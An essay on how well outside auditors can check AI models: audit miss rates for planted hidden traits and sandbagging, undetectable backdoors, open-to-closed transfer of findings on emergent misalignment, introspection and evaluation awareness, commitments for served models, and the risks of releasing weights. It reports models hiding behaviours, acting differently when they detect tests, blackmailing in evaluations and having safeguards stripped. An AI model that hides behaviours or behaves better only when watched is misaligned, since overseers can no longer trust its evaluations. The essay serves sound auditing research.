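If an inspection with a miss rate of 9.5 percent finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. AuditBench's agent missed 64.5 percent of traits using ordinary chat. At that rate, the chance falls only to 6.7 percent, so a clean result is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. If a developer reports finding nothing but gives no miss rate, readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

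This arithmetic treats the planted traits as a fair sample of the traits that matter. Nobody can draw a random sample of the dangerous traits that future models might develop, because nobody has a list of them. The 9.5 percent limit applies only to traits like the ones the researchers planted, in models like the ones they used.

### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

The main objection to this approach is that a planted trait may be easier or harder to find than one that develops during ordinary training, and there is evidence for both.

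Karvonen and colleagues explain that planted traits can be easier to find because training a model intensively on one narrow behaviour tends to leave conspicuous traces in its activations. For instance, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word even when the prompt has nothing to do with it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. This may be why the same kinds of tools did well in earlier games and failed in their test.

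Planting can also make a trait harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. The researchers retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The *logit lens*, which shows the words an activation makes most likely, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In 19 models from another public set, its success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage to the models causes some of the tools' failures on planted traits. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to sandbag by a team trying to win a game may be harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident.

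The most direct evidence that the training method affects what tools reveal comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless traits (false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines) in two small models, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each trait showed about equally often under every method. Even so, how often the tools revealed a trait varied widely between methods. An activation oracle identified the trait 41.1 percent of the time on average in directly trained models and 16.3 percent in models made by a less direct route. The easiest method to audit often differed from trait to trait. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed the results little for the one trait they tested this way, so the differences were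 probably not noise.

Their tools also worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original. Other researchers are developing this approach, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two such methods on AuditBench. But as Szablewski and colleagues point out, many frontier models have no natural reference model.

Zhong and colleagues defend planted behaviours by arguing that a tool that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is a good argument when the planted trait is the easier case, though the damage that Wang and colleagues found makes that less certain. However, success on an easy planted trait is only weak evidence that a tool can find a subtle natural one, and a developer claiming that a danger is absent would cite such a success.

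A better reply is to test each tool on models made in several ways, as both Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues recommend. On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest recipe and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Since nobody knows which recipe is most like ordinary training, a developer claiming that something is absent should use the miss rate from the hardest one. A natural trait could still be harder to find than any planted one. Developers can partly check for this by including known natural traits in the tests, such as the rise in evaluation awareness that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

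### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better benchmarks can't remove every limit. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two results about backdoors planted by a dishonest trainer:

- An auditor who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This holds for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, as long as secure digital signatures exist.
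- For two simple types of network, even an auditor who has the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve. The proof for the other relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

Cryptographers still rely on lattice problems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a newly published quantum attack poses no immediate threat to lattice-based encryption standards.

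The second result matters more here because it shows that having the weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor can detect a backdoor. But it covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which are very different from modern language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. These networks must have a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. Within those limits, the backdoored and honest models are so similar that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. Another extension covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far too inefficient for practical use. They also note that in one of the 2022 constructions, anyone could fool the model more effectively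 without the key than the key's owner could with it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for a common kind of attack, in which the trainer teaches the backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the proof leaves open how to detect a backdoor, and reconstructing one requires examples of the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't yet know whether a backdoor exists is unlikely to have.

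These theorems concern a trainer acting in bad faith. An unwanted behaviour that a model learns by accident has no secret key protecting it, so the theorems give no reason to think it is undetectable. But they do rule out an efficient test that could certify any model as clean, regardless of who trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. Their white-box backdoors depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training, so an auditor could supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer used them. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and the method works only if the auditor already knows exactly how the training should be done.

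## Moving from an open model to the closed model people use

Most of the outside tests described so far used open-weight models, but many of the safety claims that matter to the public concern closed models such as Claude. Arguing from open models to closed ones can fail in two ways. A finding in an open model may not hold in a larger closed one (a failure of *transfer*), and the model that someone inspected may not be the one the public uses (a failure of *identity*).

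For transfer there is some direct evidence, because researchers have looked for the same internal finding in both kinds of model.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside GPT-4o, a closed model, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activity on 44 prompts before and after the bad training. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

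The strongest feature, labelled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down in misaligned copies suppressed such answers. Its activity also rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test. That would make it a useful early warning, but outsiders can't rerun the experiment on GPT-4o.

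Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the same pattern in four open-weight models with public dictionaries. They chose candidate features partly by label and counted a feature as working if steering with it produced misaligned replies while at least 90 percent of replies stayed coherent.

| Model | Candidates that worked | Strongest feature | Misaligned replies when steered |
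|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |

The effect depends on which features are steered. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, random features from the same pool averaged 0.06 to 0.2 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the candidates. Three of the four Llama features also matched ones that two other researchers had found with a different selection method.

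The results in open models support the general claim that models contain features for unpleasant characters, some of which can produce misalignment. The details replicated less well. Among the strongest features in the open models, only Gemma 3's resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to consistently repair misaligned copies, whereas GPT-4o's feature could both cause misalignment and repair it. Someone who had seen only the open models could have predicted that GPT-4o would have such features, but not which one would matter most or how strong it would be.

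### Injected thoughts

Anthropic's experiments on introspection also began with closed models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the direction for a concept such as "all caps" to Claude's activations, told the model that a researcher might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

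Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 percent of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32 percent, depending on the layer. These figures are higher than Claude's but not directly comparable, because Lindsey counted only replies that also named the concept. By that standard, the open models reached at most 14 and 13 percent. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control runs and Llama gave none in 50. By the same calculation as for planted traits, this still allows false-alarm rates of up to 9.5 percent for Qwen and 5.8 percent for Llama.

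Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Steering also made Qwen agree to some odd suggestions. At one setting, it reported 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

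Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a stricter control. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Claude's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer, the models couldn't distinguish these trials from real injections. Their reports may therefore show only that they detected something unusual. This is a serious objection to the Claude result, but the evidence comes entirely from other models because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested.

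A fourth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection, but it may still have detected some. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, that denied injections by default, even though the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed signs of detection. A replication can therefore fail because of how detection is measured.

Late training also matters. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study whose team included Anthropic researchers, tested successive snapshots of an OLMo model and found that it could tell injections from controls only after preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a direction linked to refusals raised the detection rate from 11 to 64 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7 percent. Lindsey had noticed that versions of Claude trained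 to avoid refusals also did better than some older production models.

This agreement between open and closed models is encouraging, but transfer is still hard to judge because two models of the same size can give opposite results depending on their late training. Developers of closed models rarely publish enough about that training for outsiders to choose a comparable open model.

### Steering evaluation awareness

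When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 away from recognising tests, the model misbehaved moderately more, while steering along random control directions had much smaller effects. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a blackmail test. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, directions built from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about where someone puts a book, changed the blackmail rate as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. If so, the changes in GLM-5's behavior may have had little to do with awareness of being tested.

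The two results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic saw its main effect in staged audits, mostly as cooperation with misuse, and Opus 4.6's blackmail rate stayed near zero under steering. A control direction is not very informative about a behaviour that hardly ever occurs. Repeating the staged audits on GLM-5 would give a closer comparison.

Results vary across other open models too. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B changed its performance on three separate tasks, and steering with random directions of the same size reproduced none of the effects. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost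 never mention being tested in scenarios of this kind, so researchers can't use a drop in such remarks to confirm that steering worked.

The internal signal seems to transfer better than its effects. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and used it to rank test prompts against real user messages. In all six open models, the direction at the best layer ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user message more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the direction barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four it was no higher than for random directions.

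Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models and had a judge score, from 0 to 3, how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested. The largest increases ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. They didn't measure whether the models behaved worse, so their work supports the existence of the signal Anthropic manipulated but not Anthropic's finding about misuse.

Researchers sometimes can't run an experiment on the closed model for which the result would matter most. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of the two models the researchers steered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest awareness rate in the sample, 42.6 percent, and a low bias score of 12.7 percent. It may have had little bias, or it may have behaved well because it detected a test, but the researchers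 couldn't steer it to find out which.

### A test that stops working

Sometimes the test, rather than the finding, fails to transfer to the closed model. Bazzani and Mossing used natural language autoencoders to reveal facts that Qwen3-8B couldn't report, such as a book's period, and their test depended on the model being unable to report them. Claude Opus 4.8 can often answer from the text, so a correct description of its activations would show little beyond what someone could learn by asking it.

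This means only that the test can no longer show whether the autoencoders succeed on Claude. The remedy is to ask the closed model about the attributes first and keep only those it can't report reliably. Bazzani and Mossing's other tests have their own conditions. The test of misleading hints, for example, works on any model that sometimes follows such hints. When researchers state the conditions of an open-model study this way, the closed model's developer can easily check them before borrowing the method.

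### What would strengthen the inference

Success in several model families is better evidence than success in one, but the number tested is usually small. If a finding holds in four out of four families, it could still fail in up to 53 percent of families by the formula used for planted traits (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). This bound is optimistic because it treats the families as independent, and many open models learn from similar web text.

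A trend with model size would help extend findings to larger models. The misalignment rates reported by Vetter and colleagues rise with size across four models, an order that would occur by chance about 1 time in 24. But the three smallest models are close in size, at 7, 8 and 9 billion weights, and their rates already range from 16 to 35 percent. Differences in model family, late training or dictionary quality probably explain much of that range. Comparing several sizes within one family is more informative and can show the opposite trend. In the steering experiments by Heidari and colleagues, the largest effect was about 0.7 points in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and 0.2 in the 32-billion version.

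Findings can also differ in kind between small and large models. As its title indicates, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) links evaluation awareness more to a prompt's format in smaller models and more to its context in larger ones. If so, a small model that reacts to benchmark formatting would be a poor guide to the cues Claude recognises.

The most convincing evidence would be a prediction that outsiders publish before the developer tests the closed model. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that a finding transfers. They make a specific prediction that has an 80 percent chance of coming true if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If the prediction comes true, the chance of transfer rises to 89 percent:

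(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

A vague prediction that would come true 60 percent of the time anyway raises it only to 57 percent.

The work of Singh and colleagues suggests a good candidate prediction, which is that Claude will often mistake an obsession written into its prompt for an injected thought. Anthropic could test this with the tools it already has. Outsiders should also fix the scoring rules in advance. The LessWrong post *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a study whose author chose the layers and the criteria for each verdict before looking at the relevant data. A preliminary check caught a bug that compared letters with numbers and would have made every accuracy score zero.

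### Whether the inspected model is the one being served

With access to a closed model's weights, researchers would no longer have to assume that findings from an open model carry over to it, but they would still have to establish that the model they studied is the one people use. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that a provider can change a hosted model without documenting the change, after which nobody can independently repeat an earlier study.

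The weights are also only part of the product. The company adds a system prompt of standing instructions and filters that block some requests and replies. It chooses how much randomness to allow and which tools the model can use, and it may send easy questions to a smaller model. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (August 2026) that weights alone would not fully specify a released system. In Anthropic's experiment with odd and even numbers, a hint in the system prompt was enough to change Opus 4.6's answers while its weights stayed the same.

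The easiest protection is a *hash commitment*. The developer publishes the hash of its weights file, and inspectors calculate the hash of the file they receive. If they match, the inspectors have the file the developer committed to. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which a computer processing a gigabyte per second can hash in roughly half an hour. The developer can also commit to the system prompt, filters and settings by hashing each one and publishing a hash of the list of hashes. If the prompt is short, the developer should add a secret random string before hashing it, because otherwise outsiders could guess the wording and check their guesses against the hash.

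Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not that either one is running on the company's servers. Hashes also can't show that two files are similar. Companies often round a model's weights to serve it more cheaply, and the rounded file has a completely different hash even if the model behaves almost identically. An earlier training snapshot would also have a different hash. Anthropic's internals analysis of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used such a snapshot, so accurate hashes would have shown that it differed from the released model, but not whether the difference mattered to the analysis.

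Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that further training might affect whether some claims still hold. Heidari and colleagues found that the evaluation-awareness directions from three successive stages of late training were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but the effect of steering grew at each stage. A developer could probably reuse the direction from one of these stages at the next, but would have to measure its effect again.

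### Signed and attested replies

*Signed inference* connects a commitment to individual replies. The server uses a secret key to sign a record of the prompt, the reply and the committed hash, which takes almost no extra computation. The user gets a receipt that the company can't later deny issuing. The company could still sign a false record, so someone with access to the committed weights, such as an inspector inside the company, would need to rerun a random sample. If 1 percent of the receipts came from a different model, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would check whether the committed model was reasonably likely to produce each reply. A rerun may not produce identical text, because replies involve random choices and small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can change a word.

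*Attested inference* relies on hardware instead of the company's word. A processor with a protected area measures the software and weights loaded into it, and signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed. A user's software can check this signature before sending a prompt. If the protection holds, the reply came from the measured program running the committed weights, which remain secret.

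The company needs suitable chips, may have to accept slower service, and must publish new measurements whenever it changes the software. Users have to trust the chip manufacturer and hope that nobody with physical access to the machine has broken the protection. They also need someone to review the measured program, since a valid signature on an unknown program proves little. Any filter or system prompt the company applies outside the protected area remains unchecked.

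A server can produce a cryptographic proof that a reply came from the committed weights, which removes the need to trust the hardware. For large models, producing such a proof has generally required far more computing than generating the reply.

### Comparing outputs

Outsiders who have a reference copy of the model can test the service statistically without the company's help. They send the same prompts to both many times and check whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source.

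Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time. If the service answers "yes" 50 percent of the time, a tester needs about 190 replies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the service answers "yes" 59 percent of the time, the tester needs about 19,000. Using many prompts and comparing whole replies can make the test more sensitive, but small changes still take many replies to detect.

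A clear difference in outputs shows that something has changed, but the cause could be the weights, the rounding, a filter or a new system prompt. Finding no difference doesn't prove the models are the same. If a substituted model behaves differently on only 1 prompt in 100,000, a random set of 10,000 prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a prompt. A company that recognised the test prompts could also send them to the reference model and all other prompts to a different one.

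Anyone can run the reference copy of an open-weight model, so these tests are useful for checking other companies that host it. Only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can run the reference copy of Claude. Everyone else can compare Claude's replies with earlier ones they saved, which may reveal an update but can't show that the service ever matched the model Anthropic inspected.

Updates also limit the other checks. A developer could publish a new commitment every time it changes the weights, the system prompt or a filter, so users would know their version differs from the inspected one. Repeating the whole inspection after every small edit would be impractical, so the developer and inspectors would need to agree in advance which changes require a new inspection.

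## The security costs of releasing weights, activations and dictionaries

If Anthropic published Claude's weights, outsiders could steer Claude, search it for counterexamples and compare it with the service people use, instead of reasoning from other companies' models. They could also use the weights for anything else, and Anthropic could never take them back. Recorded activations and dictionaries carry smaller risks, though activations reveal much more than they appear to.

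### What a download gives away

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Downloaded models have no such filters, and nobody can revoke access to them (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*). Training a model to refuse dangerous requests affects every copy, but people who have the weights can usually remove the refusals with a little more training.

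*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately trained away the safeguards. In January 2026, researchers found hundreds of open models running without guardrails on servers around the internet (Vicens, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Reuters). These counts show that unguarded models are easy to get, but they don't measure what people do with them.

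Publication is also permanent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which warned that a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies" is impossible. The Protein Data Bank can mark a bad structure as obsolete and direct readers to a better one, but a developer that withdraws a weights file can't control the copies people have saved. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party added that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

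### Testing the worst case

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then compared the altered versions with leading open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level.

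The altered version of gpt-oss almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1. No version beat o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live system.

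According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the High level even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than counting refusals in the released version, since a determined attacker would remove them. But Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. They also used a fairly small training set and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

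Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

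A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed against an attack that combined retraining the model with supplying documents in its prompt.

OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, with little apparent effect. After training to remove refusals, gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full datasets, did about equally well on biology tests. A model can probably learn the same facts from the half that remains, so a filter has to be thorough to work. Hacking would be harder to filter out than biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

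O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models, so people who check claims about model internals can test whether an inspection method detects a known gap in a model's knowledge.

### The marginal-risk argument

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what is already possible with existing models, search engines and other tools. If criminals can already get equally good help elsewhere, publishing another model adds little security risk and gives researchers all the benefits of access to its weights.

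The evidence for added harm varies with the type of misuse. Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that there had been evidence of it for some time with image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It was still unclear how well society's existing defences would cope with voice-cloning scams.

Supporters of open models also say they offer benefits that closed ones can't. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted that people can use an open model without sharing their data with another company. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power. Open models also help defenders find and fix flaws in their own software.

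Critics object to how developers apply the test. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own framework and without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A version of the essay from the Centre for Future Generations adds that developers have no shared standards for deciding what to release. The complaint about oversight is only partly fair, because although OpenAI made the final decision alone, it ran some tests with SecureBio and got feedback from other outside groups.

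A more serious problem, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that the baseline rises as better open models are released. If each new open model is 5 percent more capable than the best one before it, no single release looks like a big step, but ten releases raise capability by 63 percent. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

### When the model is at the frontier

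A model that is well ahead of every open model fails the marginal-risk test almost by definition. Another reason not to publish it is that its developer may have underestimated how dangerous it is. The developer could respond by adding a filter or switching the model off if it were closed, but not once the weights are public.

A simple calculation brings the two arguments together. Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of enabling harm worth 10 units a month. A developer that keeps it closed and stops the harm after one month causes an expected harm of 0.5 units:

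0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5

If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues. But if an equally capable open model would have appeared five months later anyway, only the first five months count against the release:

0.05 × 10 × 5 = 2.5

Releasing a model adds almost no harm if an equally capable open model already exists. So the disagreement is mostly about how much harm the model would do and how long it would stay ahead of open models.

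GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (or Zhipu), has become the main test case for the security costs of releasing weights. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

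Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, but others also rate GLM-5.3's abilities highly. A US government testing centre called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models.

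The dispute soon spread beyond specialists. In October CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models was helping it catch up with the United States. In November the House committees said that GLM-5.3's safeguards could be stripped with a few thousand dollars of computing, and warned that the model had matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits only five months after Mythos Preview's debut. They also cited breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence that criminals use open models, but they don't show that the attacks would have failed without one.

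Much of the committees' concern is about dependence on China. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing Chinese models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. In their first group of recommendations, they propose building an American alternative, so they don't oppose open weights as such.

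The strongest reply came from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. Earlier in the autumn he had argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing risks without causing a sudden jump. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI, for instance, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

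The disclosures don't settle the argument, partly because some come from defenders looking for flaws to fix. The evidence so far shows that GLM-5.3 made powerful hacking tools easier to get, but not how much damage resulted. A developer deciding whether to publish a more capable model would have even less evidence.

### Widening access in stages

Some developers want to delay publishing weights, which is irreversible, until they know more. The American company Thinking Machines Lab explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). The company asks whether the model is safe and whether those who would have to defend against its misuse are ready. At each stage, it chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. Before publishing weights, it can offer monitored access through its own servers, let customers train the model there, or give vetted defenders early access.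 A model that is too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve.

The company had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was at the frontier, so it mainly asked whether they would add to the risk from existing open models. It also considered whether they might make harm easier in other ways, such as by being customisable or handling images and audio. It ran its own tests, trained the models to bring out their worst-case abilities, and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, evaluation awareness and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

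This is a sensible way to use the marginal-risk test, because it doesn't treat a good result as sufficient. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly favours openness where people can manage the risks, along with investment in public readiness. But the company still judges its own evidence, and Thinking Machines admits that every expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse the model.

The early stages of a staged release can be very short. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and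 had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the weights, which anyone could download within weeks of the announcement.

### Recovering text from activations

Recorded activations can reveal the text that produced them almost word for word, even though a reader sees only lists of numbers. Releasing them instead of weights can therefore be unsafe, although nobody can run a model from them.

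Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. Exceptions are possible, but ordinary training has essentially no chance of producing them. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

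They then wrote a program that recovers the text from its activations. It works because each activation depends only on the current token and those before it. Suppose a model knows three words, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and the hidden text is "dog cat". The program runs each word through the model and finds that only "dog" produces the first recorded activation. It then runs "dog cat", "dog dog" and "dog fish" and compares each result with the second recorded activation. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 120,000, this takes at most 120 million trials, and the program can use gradients to try likely tokens first.

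Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The method recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token web excerpts exactly, and 97.5 percent with a longer and wider search. Most of its mistakes were on common words such as prepositions, and it almost always recovered the content words, which are the ones that matter for privacy. In a comparison, Nikolaou's program recovered all 100 excerpts, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

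The risk also exists for larger models and longer texts. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical conversation from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The result scored 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens.

All these methods require the model's weights, but text can still be recovered from activations when the weights are secret. Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate activations into text, using activations from texts they already had. It scored 81.6 on texts of about 1,000 tokens. None of the four defences they tried, which included rounding the activations and adding noise, could stop this attack without making the activations much less useful. The possible attackers they name include a safety auditor who has permission to see the activations and secretly keeps a copy.

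A developer should treat activations from private conversations as if they were the conversations themselves. Activations from public text reveal nothing private, but they could help an attacker train a translator that turns the model's activations into text. If activations from private conversations with the same model leaked later, the attacker could read them.

User privacy limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness in under 1 percent of real claude.ai conversations, and it can't publish the activations behind that figure without exposing its users. It could run the same analysis on conversations that users have agreed to make public, though those users might not be typical.

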